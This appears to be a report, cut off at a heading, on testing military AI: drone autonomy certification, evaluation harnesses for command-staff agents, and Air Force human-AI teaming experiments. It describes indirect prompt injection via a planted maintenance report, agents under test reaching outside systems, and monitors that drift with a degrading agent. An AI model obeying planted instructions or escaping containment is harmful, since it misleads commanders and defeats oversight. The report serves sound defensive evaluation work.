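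Testers can give every supplier's software the same simulated attack, which makes the competition fairer. The Department of Defense advises testers to start with mostly simulated forces and add people and real platforms as the system matures.

False contacts usually enter the software after the sensor stage, so the test can miss sensor errors. Contacts can also arrive late, and at a closing speed of 600 m/s, a half-second delay puts a contact 300 metres out of position unless the software corrects for it. The test team must also keep the aircraft clear of real hazards while it manoeuvres to avoid simulated ones.

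The live shot could show that the missile left the aircraft safely and that the data link worked. General Dale White, the Pentagon official who oversees the programme, said the shot let the team check its digital models against actual data, according to Air Force Times. A target that reflects no radar waves can't show whether the missile's own seeker would have found a real aircraft. The Air Force would need shots at real target drones to show that.

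### Finding out why the software made a mistake

Suppose a CCA on patrol suddenly turns for home. An outside camera shows the turn but not the reason. With cognitive instrumentation, testers record what the software perceived, inferred and chose. The log might show that the radar reported a contact at 40 kilometres, the software classed it as an enemy fighter with 90% probability, and the planner then rated retreat above its other options. If the contact was really an airliner, the radar worked correctly but the software misclassified what it detected.

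Testers can check this by replaying the flight in simulation with the correct label. If the software stays on patrol, the planner probably works and the engineers should fix the classifier. If it still turns for home, the planner also has a fault. Without the log, engineers might retrain the classifier, see the same retreat again and not know why.

According to the Department of Defense, testers can use this kind of recording to distinguish between coding errors, poor algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors. The department also admits that resources for cognitive instrumentation are lacking, and warns that testers may have more data than they can analyse. Some neural networks turn sensor readings directly into commands, without any intermediate inference that testers can read. With these networks, testers may have to vary one input at a time and see when the decision changes,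 which is slower and gives a less certain answer.

Testers also can't easily compare errors in the mission software if the rival companies writing it each record different things. The Air Force could solve much of this by requiring a common log format through A-GRA, with the software version and time in every entry. Writing this into the contracts before choosing a main supplier in 2027 would be much cheaper than negotiating for the data afterwards.

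### What a task approval contains

Task-based certification works best when the task is narrow. "Fight alongside an F-22" is too broad, but a test team can measure whether the aircraft, carrying two missiles and with a working data link, can hold a position two kilometres behind an F-22 in daylight.

The team breaks a mission into these tasks and sets limits for each on measures such as position error, response time and number of interventions. It tests each task first in simulation and then in the air, including with failures such as a lost link. If the evidence is good enough, the responsible official approves the task within the tested conditions. When the software changes, the approval might expire, or it might continue only if the new version still passes certain tests.

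The Department of Defense recommends withholding approval for tasks that the system is not yet trusted enough to perform. A CCA could therefore enter service carrying sensors and following a fighter, while its software for attacking targets remains in testing. The Air Force would get some use from the aircraft sooner, and testers would have more flight data for the harder tasks. But commanders would have to observe the limits, and in a war they would be under strong pressure to ignore them.

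The Air Force's weapons tests followed a similar sequence. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a "deliberate, phased test progression", with flights carrying inert missiles to check handling, then tests of the data link in a simulated environment, then the live shot. This is good evidence that the Air Force adds risk gradually, but not that it formally approves one task at a time.

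The comparison with student pilots is useful but limited. A student who can land in a light crosswind can probably handle a slightly stronger one, and will recognise when the wind is too strong. Learned software may fail without warning after a small change in conditions. A software update can also remove the ability to land, which a pilot wouldn't lose overnight.

### Tracking failures against test hours

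A growth curve shows whether a system is improving as engineers find and fix its faults. Testers choose an event to count, such as a loss of control or a wrong decision. Here the event is an intervention, meaning that a person or monitor overrides the autonomy. A common model is

*N*(*t*) = *λ* × *t*^*β*,

where *N*(*t*) is the total number of interventions after *t* test hours, *λ* sets the scale, and *β* shows the trend. If *β* is 1, interventions keep coming at the same rate. Below 1 they become less frequent, and above 1 they become more frequent.

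Suppose testers have counted 10 interventions by 20 hours and 20 by 100 hours. Then

*β* = ln(20 / 10) / ln(100 / 20) ≈ 0.43, and *λ* = 10 / 20^0.43 ≈ 2.75.

The intervention rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, *λ* × *β* × *t*^(*β* − 1), which equals *β* × *N*(*t*) / *t*. At 100 hours this is 0.43 × 20 / 100 = 0.086 per hour, or one intervention every 11.6 hours. The average over the whole period, 20 interventions in 100 hours, is one every five hours, which understates how good the latest version is.

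| Test hours | Total interventions | Hours per intervention at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 (observed) | 4.6 |
| 100 | 20 (observed) | 11.6 |
| 400 | 36 (predicted) | 25.6 |
| 4,400 | 102 (predicted) | 100 |
| 250,000 | about 580 (predicted) | 1,000 |

The last two rows show that a programme aiming for one intervention per 1,000 hours can't reach that rate by flying more if its faults disappear at this pace. It needs better fixes, a redesign, or a limit on what the aircraft may do. The operators' workload also grows with the size of the fleet. If 150 aircraft each flew 100 hours a year with one intervention every 25.6 hours, operators would have to intervene almost 600 times a year.

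Twenty events also leave a wide margin of error. If a full fit to the times of all 20 interventions gave the same *β*, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.64. That uncertainty alone means the forecast for 400 hours could be between one intervention every 13 hours and one every 53, so a programme office that sees only the figure of 25.6 hours will be far too confident in it.

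### When an update breaks the forecast

The model assumes that one system gradually loses its faults under similar conditions. A large software update can restart that process. Suppose the Air Force installs a new supplier's package at 100 hours, and the package is as immature as the first one was at the start. The old curve predicts 1.6 interventions in the next 20 hours, but the new software would cause about ten.

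If the old forecast still held, there would be less than a 3% chance of five or more interventions in those 20 hours, so five would be a sensible point for testers to stop using the old curve. After a complete change of supplier, they should start a new curve with the first flight rather than wait for five interventions.

A change in the type of flying can mislead them just as badly. If a team flies 50 hours of mock combat and then 50 hours of gentle formation flights, interventions will fall even if nobody has improved the software. The Department of Defense warns that most growth models don't account for changes in the environment. Separate curves for each task would help, though each would draw on fewer events and so have a wider margin of error.

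### How much to test again

Regression testing after an update should depend on what changed and what the changed part can affect. The following would be a reasonable starting point for the CCA.

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to one isolated mission function | Airframe, weapons and unrelated functions | That function, functions that use its output, past failures, a short live flight |
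| Mission software from a new supplier | Airframe handling and safe weapon release, within the range of commands already tested | Every mission task, lost links and other failures, work with human pilots |
| New autopilot | Weapon hardware and some simulated tests of mission decisions | Handling at every approved weight and balance, then a sample of mission tasks |
| Same mission software on the other aircraft type | Tests of decisions that don't depend on the airframe | Timing, sensors, manoeuvres and weapon release |

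A common architecture helps most with the second row. If the old and new packages send the autopilot the same kinds of command, testers can skip some of the handling tests but must still check the commands themselves. The new package might order much sharper turns than the old one ever did, or send ten corrections a second instead of two, and so push the aircraft into untested conditions.

Testers can check new software without another flight by giving it the sensor recordings from earlier flights and listing every decision that differs from the old software's. Engineers can then judge whether each difference is an improvement. The recordings become less useful after the first difference, because a different turn would have changed what the sensors saw afterwards. From that point the team needs a simulator that responds to the software's decisions. The Department of Defense also recommends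 including failure cases in the repeated tests, to confirm that the system still handles them safely after code changes.

UA.News reports that Shield AI expects the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Simulation could make part of this possible. In eight hours, a thousand computers running two-hour missions at normal speed could complete 4,000 missions. If none failed, the team could claim a failure rate below about 0.075% in the simulator. A single test rig with the real aircraft computer would complete only four missions in that time.

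Overnight updates therefore look realistic for small, isolated corrections if a short live check follows in the morning. An overnight update that introduced a new way of choosing targets would leave testers with almost no evidence from outside the simulator. A sensible rule would return the affected task to restricted status until it had been tested in enough live flights, and let the aircraft continue with its other approved tasks.

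The competition adds to the testers' work because three software packages on two aircraft types make six pairings. If each pairing had ten tasks and each task needed 59 trials without a failure, testers would need 3,540 successful trials, and any update might require them to repeat some. The Air Force will not run all of these trials as live flights.

Small samples also make it hard to choose between packages. If one package needs intervention in three of 20 flights and another in six of 20, the difference could easily be chance, since two equally good packages would show a gap at least that large about 45% of the time. The choice will have to rest partly on shared simulated scenarios, logs of the software's decisions and pilots' opinions.

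### Whether separate approvals add up to a mission

Suppose testers have approved five tasks: taking off, joining a fighter, searching an area, making a simulated attack and returning to base. If each task succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, a mission that requires all five succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95^5). A mission planner who sees 95% on each certificate may expect a much higher success rate for the whole mission.

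The tasks are also unlikely to be independent. A small navigation error in the first can spoil all the rest. And some failures occur only when the aircraft changes tasks or does two at once. Software that holds formation and evades missiles well may still respond badly when a missile appears during formation flight, because it has to choose between avoiding the missile and avoiding the F-22 beside it, and neither task's approval covers that choice. Five tasks allow 20 changes from one to another and ten simultaneous pairs, although many would never occur in practice.

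Testers can include the changes of task by using complete, representative missions for the 59 clean trials needed to claim a failure rate below 5%. To make the same claim by testing the five tasks separately, they could show, with 99% confidence for each task, that it fails less than 1% of the time. This would take 459 clean trials per task, or 2,295 in all, and would still leave out the changes of task.

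Task tests are still worthwhile because they are cheaper to run and their failures are easier to diagnose. They can show which missions are ready for a full trial, and they let the Air Force use the aircraft for simple work while it waits for that trial. But approving each task separately shouldn't automatically approve a mission that combines them. Testers should approve each important combination as a separate task, based on its own evidence.

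Emerald Flag could provide some of the first evidence of this kind. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. Large exercises produce realistic situations that nobody planned, but each may occur only once. Testers will learn more if they record enough data to recreate the interesting ones in simulation and rerun them with small changes.

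### Plans to 2032

Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI are competing in the first of two six-month rounds. Helfrich said the Air Force would keep one or two for the second round, which should end in summer 2027 with a single main supplier whose software meets the standard for initial operational use. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reports that the Air Force now wants at least 500 by 2032. The 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to buy the aircraft.

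Testers already use surrogates, and the July shot demonstrated LVC testing on a CCA. Both should be routine well before 2029. Growth curves are an established way to track hardware reliability, but it is unproven whether they can predict an AI's decisions. Task-based certification and a common log of the software's reasoning are still proposals for this programme. Approvals for simple tasks such as transit and formation flying are likely by 2029 to 2031, if the Air Force chooses to issue them, because testers can easily measure success and repeat the flights often. Approval for independent groups of CCA in combat is much less likely, because enemy behaviour and changes of task create more combinations than testers can cover in live flights.

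Retesting will continue after the Air Force chooses a main supplier, because the software contracts run for six years and it can license a package from any of the six companies in the pool at any time. A library of repeatable tests would be useful throughout that period. The government should keep the library, because a supplier that loses its place could otherwise take the tests with it.

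## AI agents for command staffs: test harnesses and assurance claims

Command staffs, like the drone programme, deal with rival suppliers and frequent updates, but their software handles reports and messages instead of flight controls. Companies now offer much of this software as AI agents, which are AI models with tools and memory that let them pursue a goal over many steps. If an officer asks which units could reinforce a position by morning, an agent might query several databases, compare readiness reports, estimate travel times and draft a proposal.

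In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked industry for an evaluation harness. This is software that runs different AI models or agents through the same tests and records the results in one format. In June, before any award for the harness had been made public, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents for battle management and targeting.

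### What the Pentagon has built and tested

The Defense Innovation Unit is pursuing the harness with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. Companies had less than two weeks to respond to the call, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026). Under the Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), such a call goes through three phases and may end in a prototype contract. No award had become public by early November, so this report treats the harness as proposed.

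Agent Network is further along. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The main contractors are Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents, and Palantir, whose Maven Smart System already supports targeting at American commands. The department promised rigorous testing throughout development and fielding, but no results appear to be public. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the group of projects that includes Agent Network had missed a July deadline for demonstrations (*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026).

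Officers are already using related tools. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that the question was now how to extend such technology to more than three million users, not whether it works.

An official at Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, told Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, that specialists on the command's operations floor built about 33 AI tools in the first two weeks of the campaign. About half remain in use. The specialists aimed to deliver a first version of each within 24 hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) found no independent confirmation of the count. One tool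 summarised the previous day for the commander in 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five hours of staff time. Continued use suggests that officers find the tools helpful, but someone who reads the summary instead of doing the work has little chance of noticing what it left out.

Testers will have to work quickly. Kane and Chaudhry describe a rule that gives the Pentagon 30 days to adopt new models, and a board that can waive testing requirements. On 31 August officials added Grok and ChatGPT to a Pentagon portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Staff can also build their own agents. A defence intelligence official called keeping track of every agent's performance a major challenge (Defense One, 2026, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

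### The parts of the harness

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes five imagined command systems. One that makes a good test case is an agent that tracks units across a theatre of operations and proposes new tasks for them as they finish old ones, take losses or redeploy. It decides for itself which reporting systems and logistics feeds to query, and it doesn't wait for the commander to ask.

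To compare several suppliers' versions of this agent, the harness needs a common interface, much as MAITE gives vision tools a common format. The harness would present each version with the same starting situation, answer its requests for data and record every step. The call, quoted by the defence journalist Michael Peck, requires rules that give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". Testers must also decide whether to compare models, with the harness supplying the tools and instructions, or complete products, with suppliers bringing their own. Research cited by Richard and colleagues found that the framework around the models affected performance about as much as the choice of model did, so a staff needs results for the exact product it will use.

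The mission benchmarks are sets of tasks with scoring rules. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026) says suppliers must identify the capabilities a mission needs and break them into measurable tasks. For the allocation agent, one capability might be moving units without exposing the main attack. Tasks to measure it could include finding every unit that can move within six hours, noticing that two readiness reports conflict, and rejecting a unit that lacks fuel. Suppliers must also set baselines with open models, because the government can keep a copy and rerun it years later, while a company may change or withdraw a model it hosts.

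The harness must also simulate degraded networks. Testers might cut the logistics feed from minute 10 to minute 40, delay one division's reports by an hour, and repeat the same faults for every supplier's agent. A good agent would mark the affected units as uncertain and propose only moves that don't depend on the missing data. A poor one would keep using the last fuel figures it received and present its proposals with the same apparent confidence as before.

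Automated adversarial tests run hostile prompts and known attack patterns against the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, an enemy hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a false maintenance report might include a line telling the agent to list a damaged unit as ready. The report can pass every format check because the danger lies in how the model interprets the words. Even a low success rate may be too high. If each planted message has a 1% chance of working and the enemy gets 100 of them into the feeds, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent.

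Decision makers then need a report they can act on. It should name the versions of the model, tools and instructions, and give the number of runs and the spread of results, because a commander can't learn much from a single score of 87%. It should also describe the worst failures and list the conditions that nobody tested. The call also asks for comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It asks for continuous monitoring that takes in and tests new models automatically, which would help with the 30-day rule.

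### Keeping the agent inside the test

AI companies disclosed in July 2026 that agents under test had reached the systems of outside organisations, so a test range must also contain the agent. Containing the allocation agent is awkward because testers want to see whether it tries to send an order without approval. They can give it a copy of the messaging system that delivers nothing, and passwords that work only on the range. The logs and the stop control should be on computers that the agent can't reach. Before the trial, the team can run a simple program that tries every route out of the range, and close any that are open.

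These precautions make the test less realistic. An agent on an isolated network sees only the documents that testers have copied there, so it may never encounter the odd or hostile material found on live systems. Moving the agent onto live systems gradually can reduce this problem. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the command trained its network agents and ran them in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, before gradually letting them work on the Army's own network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none had strayed. The command hasn't published how many trials that statement is based on.

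### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

A harness can collect results, but somebody must still argue that those results apply to the fielded agent. Richard and colleagues, working through the research organisation Arcadia Impact, examined that argument. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified the assumptions about the test article behind each method and grouped them into eight. The table applies these eight assumptions to the allocation agent.

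| Assumption behind existing tests | How the allocation agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two moves in the same class may carry very different risks |
| Testers know the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses which feeds to query |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | New units, tools and databases join after approval |
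| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | The same situation can produce different proposals, and memory links one run to the next |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories change the agent's behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, sometimes because it has misread the commander's intent |
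| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Two helper agents may return sound plans that assume different timetables |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Proposals may arrive faster than officers can check them |

Richard and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with two proposals from an agent. One would move a maintenance unit between support areas. The other would reassign the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test plan would class both as "reassign a unit" and might sample only the harmless one.

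The diagnosis is convincing, but designers can make some of the assumptions hold again by removing features. If they wipe the agent's memory at every change of shift and lock its list of tools, testers again have a nearly fixed test article. The staff would lose some of what it wanted from the agent, since incoming officers would have to rebuild the context, but that may be acceptable for a first release.

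### Fifty steps at 99% each

Suppose the allocation agent takes 50 steps to produce a proposal and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. At 99.9% per step it would be about 95%.

The steps are not independent, because the output of each becomes part of the input to the next. If the agent misreads a unit's location at step 3, its travel times and fuel estimates will probably be wrong too. The average reliability of the steps is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent completes the whole task without error. For example, two agents could each carry out 100 missions of 50 steps and get each step wrong exactly once, which makes both 99% reliable at every step. An agent whose errors all fall in the same mission would complete 99 missions without error, while one whose errors each fall in a different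 mission would complete only 50.

The result could be worse than 50%, because testers often test a step with correct inputs, which it may not get in a real mission. It could also be better, because an agent that checks its work may repair an early mistake and still produce a sound proposal.

As with the drones' missions, testers can avoid most of this uncertainty by running the whole task, and 59 runs without a failure would again support a failure rate below 5%. The team must restore the agent's memory to the same starting point before each run. The 59 runs contain 2,950 steps, but the team must count runs, not steps, as trials, or it will be far too confident.

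### Scoring the whole sequence

A harness that grades only an agent's final answer can also miss a bad sequence of actions. For example, it would give full marks to two agents that proposed the same sound move, even if only one of them had checked current reports and waited for approval. The other might have relied on a week-old report that happened to be right, then sent the unit its orders before the commander had seen the proposal.

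Richard and colleagues therefore recommend judging the trajectory, which is the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and messages. Testers can write rules for the log, such as "an approval must come before any tasking message". A program can check these rules however the agent words its messages, and testers can reuse them when the supplier changes the model. Specialists must review the steps that no simple rule covers, which is slow and expensive.

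The log also helps testers address a technical objection to language models. In the Defense One article, Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argues that such a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, or small unit of text, and that it can't avoid making things up on tasks that need more. An agent can get around the limit by passing a hard calculation, such as scheduling 80 convoys over three bridges, to ordinary planning software. Testers can see from the log whether it did so or wrote down a plausible schedule without doing the calculation.

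A second language model could grade thousands of logs cheaply, but the evidence for such judges is discouraging. Richard and colleagues report that no judge did well across all task types in the first expert-annotated benchmark. Rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning altered the verdicts. In another experiment, when researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider model judges better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification. That seems right, especially where an enemy may be able to influence the text the judge reads.

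### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command use". They derive ten narrower claims that an assurance case could contain and list candidate methods for each.

| Claim | Methods proposed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trusted only for a stated role and context | Declare the operating domain, as makers of self-driving cars do, and sample scenarios from it | An enemy keeps changing the domain |
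| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Step-by-step review, rules over logs, paired runs, model judges | Cost of labelling, unreliable judges |
| A program checks high-consequence actions before they take effect | Formal rules at the point where the model calls a tool | Commanders' goals are vaguer than formal rules |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from random variation | Repeated runs from the same start, behaviour monitors, memory tests | A stable average can hide local failures |
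| Testers can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | Detailed logs, replay, deliberate changes to memory | Developers rarely record where each memory came from |
| A correction reaches everything that depends on the error, in time | Tests of deletion and rollback, maps of dependencies | The agent may act on old copies first |
| Evidence about the parts holds for the assembled system, or testers can explain the difference | Tests of the whole system with different structures, attacks on the whole | Covers only the scenarios tried |
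| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages, structured handovers | Handover standards are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure of the whole system to its origin | Planted faults, independent checks at handovers | Checks miss well-formed but wrong content |
| Testers can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge from the group | Measures of group behaviour during tests and service | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

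The claim about checking actions looks closest to practical use, because the method resembles the runtime monitors on aircraft. A program could block every tasking message that lacks an approval. It could also block any move of a screening unit within six hours of an attack, but only if an officer had thought to write that rule. It couldn't detect an unwise move that the rules permitted.

Claims about groups of agents have much weaker support. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues describe, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it gives testers good reason to attack the assembled system as well as its parts. Random variation also makes groups hard to compare. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported improvement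 was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

### The missing assessment of human supervision

Richard and colleagues identify human supervision as one of the eight assumptions but don't assess how to test it. None of the ten claims covers whether an officer can spot a bad proposal and stop it. Testing this would require experiments with people, which fall outside the practices Richard and colleagues reviewed. It would also require a stable measure of the agent's performance, because whether an officer trusts the agent too much depends on how good it is.

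This is a serious omission for Agent Network, whose main stated safeguard is that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If an agent makes 240 proposals in a 12-hour shift, one officer has three minutes to review each. An approval rate of 99% might mean the proposals are excellent or the officer has stopped reading them. Testers can plant bad proposals and count how many the officer rejects. Richard and colleagues also recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. The Air Force's decision experiments offer better measures of how people and AI perform as a team.

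The study's other findings also need caution. They are based on public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. The weaknesses are inferred from descriptions of agents and test methods, not from trials. Many of the proposed remedies come from papers that haven't completed peer review, and none has evidence from command conditions. The study is therefore a strong guide to what an assurance case should address, but weaker evidence of how often real command agents fail.

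### Evidence with an expiry date

An acceptance decision normally stands until somebody declares a change to the system. This rule fails for an agent with memory, because its behaviour can change while its software stays the same. During a week of operations, the allocation agent might infer that one brigade always overstates its fuel and discount that brigade's reports from then on without flagging it. Nobody would order a new test, even though the agent no longer behaves as it did when testers approved it.

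Under the approach that Richard and colleagues propose, evidence has conditions under which it expires, and the decision to field the agent becomes a continuing one. An approval for the allocation agent might lapse on any of these events:

- The supplier changes the model, its instructions or its tools.
- Another agent or a new database joins the system.
- The agent's behaviour moves outside the range that testers measured.
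- Ninety days pass without a new test.

The expiry date is useful because the other triggers work only if someone notices them. When an approval lapses, the agent could drop to a safer role, such as collecting reports without proposing moves, so that staff don't have to choose between full use and switching it off in the middle of an operation.

To detect a change in behaviour, testers can keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, including its original memory, and run it on a sample of the fielded agent's inputs. Suppose that when testers run the frozen copy twice, it disagrees with itself on 6% of cases because its outputs vary randomly. On 200 cases, they would expect about 12 disagreements between it and an unchanged fielded agent. If they set the alarm at 20, random variation alone would trigger it in about 2% of checks, or roughly once a year if they check weekly. Thirty disagreements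 would be strong evidence of a real change. A specialist would then have to decide whether the fielded agent had learned something useful or gone wrong.

The fixed copy matters because some monitors keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour. If an agent gets slightly worse every week, such a monitor may adjust along with it and never raise an alarm.

Someone also has to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. Richard and colleagues separate the tester, who describes how the agent behaves, from the authority that decides whether that behaviour is acceptable for the operation. For the allocation agent, the approval could name the commander who accepts the risk of untested conditions and the officer who must suspend the agent when the evidence expires. If no one is named, an expired approval is likely to stay in force because everyone is busy.

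Army Cyber Command comes closest to this practice. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Eubank describes daily checks by human teams, retraining where necessary, and daily and weekly decisions about what agents may do alone. This shows that a command can treat an agent's permissions as provisional. The article doesn't mention fixed thresholds or expiry dates, so the decisions seem to depend on the judgement of the people watching the agents.

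### How fast test sets age

Tests can lose their value within months. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

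The two scores come from slightly different sets, because Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Military benchmarks will need the same scrutiny. If the answer key wrongly lists a bridge as able to carry a tank, the harness will penalise an agent that gets it right.

AI agents may not improve as fast at staff work as at mathematics, since many staff tasks have no single correct answer. But if a military benchmark became saturated after 14 months, testers would need three or four replacements between late 2026 and 2031. Testers can't use a saturated benchmark to choose between suppliers. If one agent completes 194 of 200 tasks and another completes 188, the gap may be due to chance, since two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about one time in seven.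 The old tasks still work as regression tests, because a drop from 97% to 85% after an update would be an obvious warning.

Keeping test data secret solves only part of this problem. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, has a new platform that grades models on exclusive data. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the answers, but it can't stop a test from becoming too easy as models improve. The Pentagon will therefore need officers who keep writing harder tasks, and it should budget for them as a permanent cost of the harness.

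### What could be routine by 2029 to 2031

A common interface, repeated runs and detailed logs are ordinary software engineering, so they could be routine well before 2029 if the Defense Innovation Unit makes an award soon. Individual commands could build simple versions without waiting for the award. Testers will probably add automated attacks next, mainly to find weaknesses. Mission benchmarks will take longer because they need experienced officers and constant revision.

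Expiring approvals for command agents are still only a proposal, but they need a policy decision more than new technology. The tools that Transportation Command kept after the Iran campaign would suit a first trial. A command could give each tool a 90-day approval and a named owner, then see how many approvals are renewed. Approving groups of agents that delegate work to each other is further off, because testers still lack validated ways to predict how such a group will behave.

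## Air Force decision experiments: measuring people and AI as a team

An officer who supervises software may correct its mistakes, approve them without looking or overrule it when it is right. The software's score alone doesn't show which of these the officer does. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) point out in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it works with its operators. The US Air Force has tried to measure both in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments that began in Las Vegas in April 2025.

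The participants are mainly air battle managers, who use radar screens to direct aircraft in combat. Software teams write AI tools on site, and the battle managers try them in a simulated battle. Deb Henley of the 505th Command and Control Wing's public affairs office wrote the official accounts, so they reflect the organisers' view of the results.

### What the 2025 experiments reported

In the first experiment, four companies and an Air Force coding team built tools to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing it, were possible, permitted and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers first worked without the tools, then faced similar scenarios with them (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The second experiment, in July, involved six companies and the Air Force's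 own team, and compared how crews chose a weapon for each target with and without AI (Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). British operators joined for the third, in September, which required complete plans, or courses of action.

| Experiment | People without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | Team decided in one-seventh of the time; tools produced three times as many valid options, with errors on par |
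| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, with accuracy on par |
| DASH 3 | 48% of plans valid, about 19 minutes each | Best tool 97% valid, in under a minute |

Only the decision time in DASH 1 clearly measures people and AI working together. For DASH 3, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) compares people alone with the best AI tool alone. The Air Force has published no validity figure for people and AI combined, although the series set out to improve that combination.

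The reported speed gain depends on what each source counted. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also divided by the number of plans and got 400-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put the gain at 16-fold for the same experiment, according to ExecutiveGov. None of these figures includes the time an officer would need to check the plans.

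That time could be considerable. Two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, three times as long as the crews took to write their own plans. In practice officers would look only at the first few, so the tool's ranking matters more than the number of solutions.

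### Plans that would not have worked

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on Ohlund's team, described DASH 2 less favourably than the press release did. He said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He told The War Zone in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that one kind of error was proposing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. A tired officer could easily miss a mistake like that, because the weapon, the aircraft and the target all look reasonable to someone who hasn't checked the forecast.

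Claude's statement is consistent with the official finding that the software's accuracy was on par with people's, since the crews made errors too. But it shows that people and software can be similarly accurate and still make different kinds of mistakes. A crew has a good chance of catching the software's mistakes if they differ from its own, but adding a person achieves little if both overlook the weather.

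Henley also reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of its recommendations that were valid from 70% to more than 90%. This is useful to the developer, but the higher figure is a forecast until someone tests the corrected tool on new problems.

### Why 97% against 48% is not a fair contest

Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution about DASH 3 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel, and put them under time pressure. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. To keep the experiment unclassified, the Air Force replaced the networks and weapons data the crews normally use with approximations. People and software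 received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company whose tool scored 97% had reworked the spreadsheets and text so its software could read them easily.

The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools. If seven tools were each 90% reliable and each wrote 30 plans, the chance that at least one would score 29 or 30 out of 30 is about 76%. A fair estimate of the best tool's reliability would require a second set of problems, which only that tool would need to attempt.

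Even so, the gap is probably too wide to be due to chance. The result is good evidence that software can assemble unfamiliar data faster and more completely than stressed people can, but much weaker evidence of how it would compare with experienced crews working on their own networks. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

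### Who scored the results

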